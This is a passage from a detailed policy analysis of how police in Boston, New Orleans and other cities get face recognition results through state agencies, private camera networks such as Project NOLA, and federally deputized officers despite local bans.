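The state's annual reports offer a partial check on whether Boston officers have made forbidden requests to the State Police. They list each request with the officer, the suspected crime and the result. There are no reliable figures for 2020 because the State Police did not separate searches for unknown people from checks for fraudulent licenses.

The Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) lists eight requests in the year from September 2021, none of them from Boston's police. The 2023 report lists 14, and the 2024 report lists 45. Two requests from September 2023 appear in both later reports, so the three reports contain 65 separate requests.

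No entry names the Boston police, although two are ambiguous. One, from a rape investigation, gives the officer's name but no department. The other is from a sergeant who wanted to identify a dead person and is listed only under "JTTF," the usual abbreviation for a Joint Terrorism Task Force.

These records are consistent with a department that has obeyed its ban since September 2021, but they do not prove it, because the tables show only searches that went through the State Police. They would not include a search that a federal agent ran as a favor to a detective, or a match that a detective received without asking. The City of Boston's statement that none of the police department's own cameras has face recognition does not rule out such cases either, since a face search needs only a photo and someone willing to run it.

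### The emergency exception in Boston's oversight ordinance

In 2021, the Boston City Council passed the *Ordinance on Surveillance Oversight and Information Sharing*, also by a unanimous vote. It requires the police and six other city bodies to get the council's approval before they acquire or use new surveillance technology or surveillance data. The ordinance leaves a gap for other governments because it defines "surveillance data" as data from technology that the city acquired or that someone operates at the city's direction. Data that the State Police collect with their own equipment for their own purposes and then pass on falls outside that definition. However, a Boston officer who logs in to the State Police system is using surveillance technology and needs approval.

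The ordinance also has an emergency exception, which lets the police acquire or use a tool for up to 30 days without prior approval if the commissioner or a designee reasonably believes that an emergency requires it. The emergency must involve danger of death, physical injury, or significant property damage or loss. Within 30 days of its end, the police must notify the council in writing and submit a report on the tool's impact. They can ask the council for more time to prepare the report.

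This exception may let the police run a face search in an emergency, even though the face recognition ban has no emergency exception of its own. The exception lets the police act "without following the provisions of this chapter," and the ban is in the same chapter of the city code. The oversight ordinance also lists face recognition as an example of surveillance technology and overrides earlier city laws that conflict with it.

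The exception is better read as waiving only the oversight ordinance. It opens "Notwithstanding the provisions of this ordinance," and elsewhere the drafters use "this Chapter" when they plainly mean the oversight ordinance alone. The council also preserved its power to ban a technology by separate ordinance. Adding a sentence that says the emergency exception does not apply to face recognition would remove the doubt.

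The police have used the exception for other tools. In July 2025 Mayor Wu, who sponsored the 2020 ban, sent the council a police report on three "Social Media Analysis Tools" under the emergency provision, as the City of Boston's *City Council Committee on Public Safety and Criminal Justice Hearing* shows. The Massachusetts Pirate Party, which opposed the tools, says in *Boston City Council stops BPD surveillance effort* (2025) that the police had begun using them months earlier. The council rejected the report six to five.

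The rejection sent the matter to a five-person advisory board, which can only make recommendations to the mayor. The mayor may then submit a revised request. The group published its account of the vote on September 1, and the next board meeting that the City of Boston lists in *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology* was on December 8.

The dispute continued in September 2026. *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* (Miller, 2026) reported that the police had acquired and deployed social media surveillance technology without the council's approval for the third year in a row. Later that month, Councillor Ben Weber filed amendments to prevent a repeat, and all but one councillor signed on, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026).

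The council has more control over money. Under the 2021 ordinance, the city may apply for surveillance technology funds but may not accept them without the council's approval. *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (Miller, 2026) reports that in November police officials urged the council to approve a $13 million federal grant for surveillance technology and emergency management in Boston and nearby communities.

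### Wording in five other cities

The Markup spoke with local officials and read official documents for the review that named Boston among six cities with loopholes. It described the exceptions in Boston, Madison and Alameda as similar to Pittsburgh's, and an aide to Wu confirmed that Boston's police might have access to the technology through other agencies. The final wording of Boston's exception is narrower than this suggests, because it excludes any match the city requested.

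Pittsburgh's exception has no such limit. The ban "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government regulates, operates, maintains and publishes. "Activities" could cover logging in to a state system, asking a state analyst for a search and acting on the result. The word "published" might narrow the exception, since governments do not normally publish police face databases, but the council does not seem to have understood it that way. Councilman Ricky Burgess said before the vote that the ban would not apply to software produced or shared by other police departments. He concluded that it "does not stop facial recognition" and voted for it under protest.

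In Alameda, an assistant city manager testified that face recognition could still help if a crime spree involved the FBI, though the city would not pay for the technology or seek it directly. That assurance resembles a request clause, but unlike an ordinance, a statement at a meeting does not bind the police.

A Madison police spokesman said officers could use face recognition provided by businesses. His counterpart in Easthampton said that its police could use such evidence from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. Boston's police could use the match from the shop in the table above, but Easthampton's approach would exclude it.

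Northampton's ban has no written exception, and the dispute is over what the ban covers. The City of Northampton (2019) forbids officials to "expend any City resources to obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system. The police chief thought this allowed face surveillance results from outside sources, while Marlow, the ACLU lawyer, thought the limit on staff time ruled them out.

Marlow is right that the ban has no exceptions, but it covers spending on a face surveillance system and, unlike the bans in Boston and San Francisco, does not mention information derived from one. An officer who reads an unrequested email from the State Police has spent time on a result but has not obtained, accessed or used the system that produced it. The chief's reading is therefore better for unrequested matches.

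Requests are harder to decide, because an officer who fills in a form asking the State Police to run a search is arguably spending city time to use their system. Section 220 has limited such requests since July 2021, however the ban is read. Northampton could have avoided most of this argument by adding "or information derived from such a system" to its ban.

### The case for other-agency exceptions

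Supporters of these exceptions point out that serious crimes cross borders. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the FBI posted photos of rioters, and Miami's police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview AI. Governor Baker said the riot showed why police needed to keep face recognition. A city that refused all outside face recognition results might be unable to help in such a case, or to arrest a violent suspect whom another agency had already identified.

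This is a good reason to let a city's police cooperate with an FBI investigation, but not to let a city detective order a search for any local crime. Of the 45 requests in Massachusetts's 2024 report, more than half concerned fraud, theft or break-ins, while two concerned homicides and one a rape. A council persuaded by the argument about serious crime could limit its exception to listed offenses, which neither Boston's ordinance nor Pittsburgh's clause does.

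Supporters also argue that police should not ignore an existing match. Any intrusion on the suspect's privacy has already happened, and discarding the name might leave a dangerous person free. Police routinely follow up tips from unreliable people, and they could treat a match with the same caution.

However, if the police can always use matches from other agencies, those agencies have a reason to keep producing and sending them. Mohammad Tajsar, an ACLU lawyer in Southern California, told The Markup, "If you create a carve-out for the cops, they will take it." Boston's request clause weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because an agency that knows the police will accept its matches can send them without being asked.

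A second objection concerns accuracy. Boston's council justified its ban by citing the technology's lower accuracy for Black and Asian American faces, and a match is no more accurate when a trooper or a shop produces it. The officer who receives the match may also know less about the quality of the photo or the other candidates on the list. Jake Laperruque, then at the Constitution Project, a civil liberties group, made this point about shops that call the police after a match.

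The last argument concerns tips whose source the police cannot trace. It comes partly from Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who supports the bans but told The Markup that police can find it hard to establish whether a tip came from face recognition. Crockford worried that police might ignore an ordinance that restricted even the use of information from outside agencies. Other departments' records would often not help police identify the source. In Miami, for example, arrest reports mentioned only "investigative means" where officers had used face recognition to identify protesters.

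This justifies excusing an officer who did not know where a name came from, as San Francisco does for accidental receipt. Boston's and Pittsburgh's exceptions go further than this justifies, because they also protect an officer who knows that the name came from a face search. A council could require the police to ask the sender how it made an identification and to record the answer. Officers would sometimes get no answer, but they would find it harder to claim ignorance.

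The arguments best support a narrow exception that covers unrequested matches in serious cases and requires a record of their source. Boston's final text meets the first condition, that the matches be unrequested. Pittsburgh's clause meets none of the conditions. It also appears to permit requests for new searches, which the arguments about existing matches and untraceable tips do not justify.

### Evidence on benefits and wrongful arrests

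The value of an exception depends partly on how often outside searches help. In Massachusetts, the 65 requests to the State Police from September 2021 to September 2024 produced 20 potential matches. The reports don't show how many of those matches were correct or led to an arrest. San Francisco's disclosed requests produced nothing, while some of Austin's led to arrests, according to Biometric Update.

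All these figures count leads, so they cannot show whether face searches reduce crime or how many suspects the police would have found anyway. In San Francisco's stabbing case, for example, an officer recognized the suspect after two face searches had failed. To measure an effect on crime, researchers would have to compare similar cities with and without access to face searches, but informal requests make it hard to know which cities lack access.

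The Massachusetts reports also give some reason to doubt that the state's conditions always work as intended. The 2023 report classifies a search about identity fraud and bad checks as an emergency, although the law requires a substantial risk of harm. The entry gives no further facts, so it may leave out a danger.

The known errors show how a false match can survive later checks. Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff each sued Detroit over an arrest that followed a face search. According to BridgeDetroit, face recognition wrongly produced Williams's photo as a possible match for the suspect in a 2018 theft from a shop. The police put it among photos of six potential suspects, and someone who worked for the shop and had seen the theft only on security video picked Williams.

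The witness had only compared the same video with a photo that the software had already chosen for its resemblance to the thief, so the selection did not independently confirm the match. The police did not look further into where Williams had been at the time, and they held him for 30 hours, according to Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013*. He settled with the city in 2024, and the police had to change how they use the technology.

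A similar problem can arise with a tip from a business. The Markup describes a lawsuit by Ousmane Bah, a New York teenager who alleged that Apple's security firm had attached his name to footage of a shoplifter. According to his complaint, the officers who arrested him saw that they had the wrong person and told him that a face recognition system had probably misidentified him. Apple denied using face recognition in its stores. According to the complaint, the real thief had stolen Bah's driver's permit and presented it when caught, which is another possible source of the error.

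Known cases like these give only a minimum count of wrongful arrests. Laperruque told The Markup that police typically hide their use of face recognition in investigations, so some people may never learn that a search led to their arrest. Exceptions for other agencies can make such errors even harder to count. Boston's ban does not require a detective who receives an unrequested match to log it, and Section 220 requires departments to document only the searches they perform.

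## Private camera networks that alert the police

Boston's exception for face recognition matches that police did not request works for a shop that occasionally phones in a tip. But in New Orleans, a nonprofit called Project NOLA has access to about 5,000 cameras, and for two years it sent face recognition matches directly to police officers' phones. The city's rules for its own departments do not bind Project NOLA. The city council wrote its laws on police face recognition after an earlier dispute over searches that other governments ran for the police.

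### New Orleans's ban and its partial repeal

New Orleans officials denied for years that the city's police used face recognition. In early November 2020 the city answered a records request by stating, "The Police Department does not employ facial recognition software." This was true only in the narrow sense that the FBI and the Louisiana State Police were running the searches. The ACLU of Louisiana (2020) then obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, dating back to 2018, in which officers asked the state's fusion center to search photos and video stills. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, said he had "no idea we even had access to this."

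That December the city council voted 6 to 1 for a ban. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, Councilman Jason Williams and a local advocacy group wrote a first draft that would also have required approval and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system, but the council dropped those requirements. The final text forbade officials to "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" face recognition or information derived from it. They could rely on evidence from someone else's search only if no city official had requested the search and it was not done "with the knowledge of" the city.

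The words "with the knowledge of" made this exception narrower than Boston's. If the police knew that a private network was scanning the streets for their suspects, they arguably could not use its matches, even if no officer had asked for them.

The ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, after New Orleans had led the country in murders for the first half of the year, the council voted 4 to 2 to let the police request face searches in violent crime investigations (POLICE Magazine, 2022). According to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), Sergeant David Barnes made the police's case for the change by telling the council about a suspected serial rapist whose picture they had during the ban. They identified him much later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. A face search might have identified him sooner, or it might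 have returned nothing, as most of the city's approved searches later did.

The 2022 law still barred the police from using face recognition as a "surveillance tool." The ACLU of Louisiana objected that the law did not ensure the public would learn of violations.

### The approved route through the state

The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) sets out the procedure for a search. An officer fills in a form certifying which crime justifies the search and that all other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed, unless the case is urgent. A supervisor approves the form, and the department's Intelligence Unit checks it. The photo then goes to a state-run fusion center in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners compare it with a database and return a match only if at least two of them agree. The officer needs other evidence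 before making an arrest.

Officers rarely used this route. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* quotes a federal audit of 19 requests from 2023, only one of which produced a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because the searches were slow and seldom found anyone. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reports that approved searches had led to an arrest in only one case since October 2022.

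### How Project NOLA works

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Homes and businesses pay a fee to host its cameras, starting at $20 a month for the simplest model, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. Some hosts buy their own cameras, and Project NOLA buys others with donations. In early 2023 it spent an $87,000 bequest on a batch that can recognize faces and detect people about 700 feet away. More than 200 of its cameras can now do this. All the video goes to a control room on the University of New Orleans campus.

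Lagarde keeps the watch list. Project NOLA wrote in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals," and Lagarde says he built it partly from police mug shots. By December 2025 Project NOLA was using its cameras to look for about 250 people on "hot lists," according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Federal, state or local agencies wanted some of them, and Lagarde had chosen others himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who has studied the network through public records, told Stanley that when an arrested person seemed to belong to a gang, staff had searched social media for the person's associates and added their pictures too.

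When a camera matched a passing face to the list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers who had installed it on their phones. The officers quickly looked the person up, went to the location and tried to arrest them. Lagarde can also enter a name or a picture and retrieve every clip of that person from the past 30 days, which lets him trace where they went before anyone suspected them.

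New Orleans does not pay Project NOLA and has no contract with it. A city that buys a camera system normally has to seek bids, approve spending and sign terms on who may see the footage, and officials can ask questions at each step. New Orleans bought nothing, so it took none of these steps. If it had, officials might have asked about Dahua, the Chinese company that made the officers' app. Neither federal agencies nor cities using federal money may buy Dahua's products. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told the Post she did not know who made the app.

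The arrangement also made records hard to obtain. Project NOLA is private, so it does not have to answer public records requests. The police do, but when Wollenweber asked about particular alerts that Project NOLA had publicized, the department told him it had no records, as he wrote in The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025). Defense lawyers face the same problem. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that a private operator does not have to share matches that could be critical evidence in court.

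### What the Washington Post found

The Post's investigation, published on May 19, 2025, found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests since early 2023. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the 2022 law limited face searches to violent crimes. Officers' reports did not mention face recognition in most of the cases for which the police supplied detailed records. None of the cases appeared in the department's mandatory reports to the council.

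A 2024 case shows how closely a detective and Lagarde could work together. The detective, investigating a snatched cellphone, sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde used clothing-recognition software to find earlier footage that showed the suspect's face more clearly, then ran a face search that suggested a name. The detective found social media photos of a man with that name, saw that his tattoos matched, and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watch list. A few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

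The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify the man but left out the face search and the alert. Barnes told the Post that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not for his location. But a detective who sends a photo to someone known to run face searches can expect that person to run one, as with San Francisco's bulletin.

Project NOLA says its face recognition cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. That figure is hard to compare with the single arrest from the approved route, which comes from records the police gave the council, because the 34 come from Project NOLA's own Facebook posts. Barnes said that Lagarde sometimes overstates the cameras' role. Nobody outside the group can check the number or learn how many alerts were wrong. Lagarde says the system produces hundreds of hits on a busy day.

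A false alert could do harm quickly, because an officer who gets a name and location has little time to look for other evidence. An ordinary face search has already led to one wrongful arrest in the region. In 2022, police in neighboring Jefferson Parish jailed Randal Reid for two crimes in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The case cost the parish $200,000, according to MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025).

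### The pause and the jailbreak

Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in early April 2025, after a captain flagged them as a possible legal problem. The Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February. In an April 8 email, she told Project NOLA to keep them off until she was sure that using the app met "all the requirements of the law and policies."

The pause only stopped alerts from reaching city officers through the app. Project NOLA's staff still received them, and Lagarde said the staff passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. Other governments also kept their access. French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, lists the US Marshals, two other federal agencies and the State Police unit that patrols New Orleans among those still getting automatic alerts. A person walking through the French Quarter under the same cameras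 could therefore still meet a state officer who had the app.

In May 2025 prisoners escaped from the Orleans Justice Center, the city's jail. Supporters of live face recognition later said that Project NOLA had helped find two of the escapees within minutes, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. This is the best-known example of what the network can do, but it is an unusually favorable one, since the police knew whom they wanted and had recent photos of them.

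### The ordinance that the council did not pass

Kirkpatrick wanted the alerts back. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she told a council committee, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert." She preferred a police-run system with limits, such as a ban on identifying people at protests. She later told NPR, "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." A group of more than 600 businesses and nonprofits also urged the council to loosen the rules.

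In June 2025 Council Members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance to permit live face recognition. The police could have used it to look for missing persons and to investigate 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching. They could have signed a contract with Project NOLA or built their own system, and they would have reported to the council every quarter. The proposal barred using the data for immigration enforcement, but Council Member JP Morrell doubted that this restriction would hold against a state law that punishes officials who refuse to help ICE.

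In *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, Agaro (2025) argued that police who had ignored modest limits should not get more authority. That is a fair objection to the powers in the proposal. The reporting rules and the option of a contract are easier to defend, because a contract would have let the city demand records and audits from Project NOLA, or end the arrangement. The council could have required reporting and a contract without allowing live alerts for purse snatching.

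After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The 2022 law stayed in force, and the council had neither approved the private network nor clearly forbidden the police to work with it. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR, "I think we've defaulted to a private model."

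The same month, Project NOLA itself cut off police officers' remote access to its cameras in protest at the city's release of footage to television producers, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. The group restored access after Kirkpatrick met its leaders on November 4. Live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. For about two months, the operator decided how the city's police could use 5,000 cameras, and the council had no vote.

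### The November emails and the meaning of "use"

Wollenweber obtained thousands of pages of police records, which Stanley described for the ACLU in April 2026. The records show that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so he could find suspects with face recognition. Officers also asked about people already in custody. One officer asked for video, from before a robbery, of a man "wearing a beige cross style bag." This request may need only clothing recognition, but it shows how the police could use the network to look back through a person's day.

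On November 5 Lagarde wrote to a detective that Kirkpatrick had visited him and that "we will soon be able to switch PN back on to the NOPD." Stanley found the phrase unclear, because in the next sentence Lagarde said he had reactivated the detective's account. Lagarde may have meant only the remote viewing that Project NOLA was restoring that week. The email is therefore weak evidence that live face alerts resumed, but the photos officers sent are much better evidence that face searches continued.

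Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photos. The police department dismissed the complaints, saying that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Under this reading, only the person who runs the software uses it, so an officer can ask for a search, get a name and make an arrest without using the technology. The city relied on the same distinction in its November 2020 denial.

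The reading fits badly with the 2022 policy, although it has some support in ordinary speech, and lawmakers who want to cover requests can say so, as New Orleans did in 2020. The approved route starts with an officer sending a photo to someone else, and the policy treats this as a use of face recognition that needs a supervisor's approval. An investigator who requested a search must also explain afterwards "how the technology was used." If a request to an outside examiner were not a use, the paperwork required of officers who followed the approved route would have served no purpose.

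The department's answer was also incomplete because its policy covers requests separately from use. Paragraph 6 requires "all requests for use of or access to facial recognition software" to go through the Intelligence Unit. An officer who emails a photo directly to Lagarde for a face search breaks that rule, whatever "use" means. Paragraph 6 applies no matter who receives the request. That weakens any defense based on paragraph 22, which forbids unapproved requests to another jurisdiction, the state or a federal agency but does not mention private groups.

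An undated draft revision, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would change several of these rules. It drops the sentence that bars face recognition as a surveillance tool and lets the police use the technology to locate people, for example when there is a warrant for their arrest. It also opens access to "authorized entities through a written agreement," which could include Project NOLA. Officers would have to log requests to any outside entity, which would be an improvement. The department cannot use its manual to authorize what a city ordinance forbids, so it would still need the council's agreement to use live alerts.

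### What is known after November 2025

The emails stop in November 2025. Wollenweber told Stanley that the department had given him no records from later months and had never ordered officers to stop using the system. Stanley thinks it is reasonable to presume that the searches continued. That is plausible, since they had already continued for seven months after the pause, but a lack of records cannot prove it.

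Project NOLA describes the police's attitude differently, saying that requests from officers fell by nearly 80% between May and September 2025, after supervisors warned that anyone who used its system could face discipline. Both accounts may be right, since supervisors can warn officers without a formal order from the chief. The 80% figure covers all requests for footage, so it does not show how many involved a face search.

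In December 2025, Lagarde told NPR that he still ran searches for state and federal police and still sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips, because he keeps track of whom they are looking for. He argues that Project NOLA is more accountable than a government system because the cameras' hosts can unplug them at any time, but the people scanned are mostly passersby, who cannot. He also says he asks for a case number with every police request and plans to publish how many requests each agency makes. Both would be useful safeguards, but they depend on him.

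The council has since acted on other surveillance, voting unanimously in August 2026 to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). The following month, New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*). Neither decision settles whether an officer may send a photo to Lagarde.

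### When a private operator becomes the city's agent

District Attorney Jason Williams, who had helped write the 2020 ban as a councilman, defended the alerts to the Post. He said a call from Lagarde about a crime was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window." Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" to avoid the legal limits on police tracking. They disagree about whether Project NOLA acts independently or on behalf of the police.

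Whether a private camera network acts on the government's behalf has legal consequences. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains the government and its agents but not private people acting on their own. Prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that helps the defense also extends to others acting on the government's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that whether a private party counts as a government agent depends on how far the government takes part in its activities, in light of all the circumstances. Lower courts often ask whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or to serve its own ends.

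Local law can define a city's agent along the same lines. A private operator is the city's agent in a search if city officials request it, direct it or knowingly take part in the arrangement that produces it, and if the operator conducts it mainly to help them. The test applies to each search separately, so Lagarde could be the city's agent when he runs a detective's photo and act for himself when he looks for a bar's stolen cash register.

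A tip from a shop normally fails the test. Suppose a grocer's cameras recognize a man whom the grocer has caught stealing before, and the grocer calls the police. The grocer chose whom to look for and wanted to protect the shop. Williams's comparison works here, but it wouldn't if a detective had given the grocer the man's photo and asked for a call when he came in.

Project NOLA's standing alerts probably meet the test, though a court could disagree. In the police's favor, Lagarde owned the system, chose the names and took no city money, and the department says it did not "condone" officers' use of the system. But officers installed the app, held accounts and acted on the alerts for two years. Unlike Miss Johnson watching from her window, the system kept a list of people the police wanted and sent their locations to officers' phones each time they passed a camera. The alerts had little purpose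 except to help the police make arrests.

The phone calls after the pause are harder to judge. If Lagarde reads a public wanted notice and reports a sighting, he resembles any other citizen. But if officers rely on his calls every week and he runs the cameras partly to make them, the arrangement starts to look like the old one without the app. A court would need to know how often he called and what officers had told him, and neither side has to publish that information.

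Stanley reports that the police gave Project NOLA permission to install private cameras on city property. Permission alone should not make an operator the city's agent, or every phone company with an antenna on a city light pole would be one. But it can still count toward agency. In *Skinner*, one reason the Court treated private railroads' drug tests as government action was that federal rules had removed legal barriers to testing. The city can also set conditions on its permission without proving agency, such as requiring anyone who mounts a camera on its poles to switch off face recognition. Boston's final ban gave up much of this power by covering only permits for third parties acting "on behalf of" the city.

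Even if a court found that Project NOLA was the city's agent, it might not find the alerts unconstitutional. Calo's concern rests partly on *United States v. Jones* (2012), but that case was about a GPS tracker that officers had attached to a car. It does not settle whether recognizing a face on a public street is a search. The wording of local law therefore matters more here than the Constitution.

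### Laws that bind private users directly

Most local and state limits on live face recognition apply to the police. The Post cites a count by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, which found that four states and at least 19 cities in other states bar their police from using it. Under such a law, a private operator can still scan every passerby, and the dispute is then whether an officer who receives an alert has "used" face recognition.

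Portland's 2020 ban avoids that dispute in restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public because it forbids the business itself to scan faces, so nobody has to prove that the police asked for the scan. Erie County, New York, passed a law in 2026 that also binds private users directly. New York City may follow. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reported in August that bills to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council. The bills would also limit how businesses share the data, which matters for tips to the police.

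The campaign's main target is an arena whose owner used face recognition to keep out lawyers who were suing it, and the bills reflect that concern with customers. But many of Project NOLA's cameras are mounted outside bars and hotels, where they scan passersby rather than customers. A ban that covers only places open to the public might apply to a camera inside a bar but not to the one above its door. To cover both, a council would also have to ban private operators from using face recognition on public streets.

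A ban of that kind would stop Project NOLA's alerts to the State Police and federal agencies, which no rule for the city's police can do. Those agencies do not answer to the New Orleans council, but Lagarde's cameras are on private walls inside the city. If the law forbade him to run the software there, he would have no alerts to send.

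## Local officers working under federal authority

The federal government deputizes some city police officers to work on joint task forces or enforce immigration law, and they keep their city jobs. A deputized officer may get a federal surveillance tool that the city forbids its staff to use. Police in San Francisco and Austin needed outsiders to run face searches for them, but a deputized officer could run one personally.

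### How ICE deputizes a police officer

The best-documented form of deputation is a 287(g) agreement, named after the section of federal immigration law that allows it. Two of the main versions apply inside jails. A third, the Task Force Model, applies on city streets and lets local officers enforce immigration law "during their routine police duties" (ICE, 2025).

To join the 287(g) program, a police agency sends ICE a signed letter of interest and a signed agreement. ICE's instructions do not mention a city council vote. But the federal statute authorizes agreements with a state or one of its political subdivisions, such as a city or county. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center, an advocacy group, points out in its *Annotated 287(g) Task Force Model Agreement* (2025) that this leaves open whether a police department can sign without the city's approval. The answer depends on state and local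 law.

ICE generally uses the same template for every agency. In the Texas National Guard's version, ICE's *Memorandum of Agreement 287(g) Task Force Model* (2025), the agency head nominates officers, who must be US citizens with at least two years of experience. Nominees must complete ICE's training, which ILRC puts at 40 hours online, and pass an exam. ICE then authorizes each officer individually for two years. Either ICE or the local agency can withdraw an officer's authority at any time and for any reason.

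The officer can then question people about their immigration status, arrest some of them without a warrant, and take fingerprints and photographs for their cases. ICE supervises only this immigration work, and the local agency supervises the rest. In the field, the officer must contact an ICE supervisor when using the federal powers, or "as soon as is practicable thereafter," so a supervisor may learn of a stop only after it is over. ILRC says close supervision rarely seems to happen.

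The agreement requires the local agency to pay its officers and buy equipment such as handcuffs. ICE pays for the computer systems that connect the officers to federal databases. Since September 2025, the federal government has offered to cover much more. An ICE fact sheet lists $7,500 in equipment for each trained officer, $100,000 for vehicles, reimbursement of salary and benefits, and overtime worth up to 25% of salary. According to ILRC's *Show Me Your Papers* (2026), ICE paid or pledged about $150 million to 120 Florida agencies between September 2025 and March 2026. ILRC doubts that the payments are legal, because the statute puts the cost on the state or local government.

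This money can also weaken a council's control of the police budget, since a department that gets free equipment doesn't need to ask for funds. San Francisco's and Boston's oversight ordinances partly guard against this by requiring approval to use a surveillance tool as well as to buy one.

Under the agreement, ICE also claims control over information that officers obtain or develop through the program, and the local agency must coordinate with ICE before releasing it. The agreement preserves state public records laws only for "solely state records." ILRC argues that an agency cannot sign away its duties under those laws. Even if ILRC is right, a city may struggle to report on searches whose results are stored in a federal database.

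### Whether a deputized officer is still a city official

Federal law strongly supports the view that a city's ban still binds a 287(g) officer. The statute lets local officers carry out immigration work only "to the extent consistent with State and local law." It counts them as federal employees only for injury compensation and certain lawsuits. The National Immigration Forum's *Reviving the 287(g) Agreements Under the New Administration* notes that the agreements also treat deputized officers as employees of their local agencies.

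ICE's template also gives local rules some protection. ICE's policies normally govern the officer's immigration work, but the template does not require the officer to break the local agency's rules or other legal restrictions unless obeying them would violate federal law. A ban on face recognition should fit within this protection, because an officer can question and arrest people without scanning their faces. If an ICE supervisor orders a scan anyway, the officer is supposed to report the conflict to ICE and the police chief, who try to resolve it. The template gives the council no part in that decision, and a chief who likes the technology may not defend the ban strongly.

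The opposing argument rests on the officer's federal role. ICE directs the officer's immigration work, and the agreement treats the officer as acting under federal authority in lawsuits over that work. If a city's ban covers only people acting on the city's behalf, a lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply to an officer making an immigration arrest, because the officer is acting for ICE. The federal government could also argue that applying the ban would regulate federal operations, which intergovernmental immunity forbids.

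The ban probably still applies to 287(g) officers. The rules on lawsuits determine who pays for an officer's mistakes and which defenses are available, but they do not cancel the officer's duties to the city. Congress also made the program depend on local law. A council could remove much of the doubt by stating that its ban covers every city employee, including those working under federal direction.

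Other task forces raise a harder case. Police on an FBI terrorism task force usually become special deputy US marshals, and the 287(g) statute's protection for local law does not extend to them. In *King v. United States* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a Grand Rapids detective on an FBI fugitive task force had acted under federal law, so a man he had beaten could not sue him under the statute that covers state and local officials. That ruling also concerned liability, not whether Grand Rapids could discipline the detective for breaking a city rule, but it shows that a court may find that an officer acted under federal law even though a city employs him.

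The wording that the supervisors added to San Francisco's ban in December 2019 refers to face recognition on city-issued software or devices. If a federal agency gave a San Francisco officer a phone with the agency's face recognition app, the officer could argue that the ban did not apply, even while working for the city.

### The ICE Task Force Module

The newest test of these rules is the ICE Task Force Module, a phone app that lets deputized officers scan the faces of people they stop. It became widely known in June 2026, when 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* reported on a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short internal form that helps officials decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review.

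The form limits the app to state and local officers whom ICE has authorized to work in the field, and it names Section 287(g) as the source of their powers. *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) points out that the form does not name a specific model of the program. The Task Force Model is still the obvious fit, because its officers work outside jails.

The officer photographs a person, and the app compares the face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the records come from the system that checks travelers at airports and borders. The app then either tells the officer not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority, or provides a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The officer decides what to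 do next.

Each photo includes the location where the officer took it. DHS keeps every new photo for 15 years, including photos of US citizens and of people who do not match any record. According to the form, officers do not notify people when photographing them and will not know their citizenship before scanning them. Police in a city that forbids them to build a database of faces could therefore add residents' faces, with times and places, to a federal one.

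### The link to Mobile Identify

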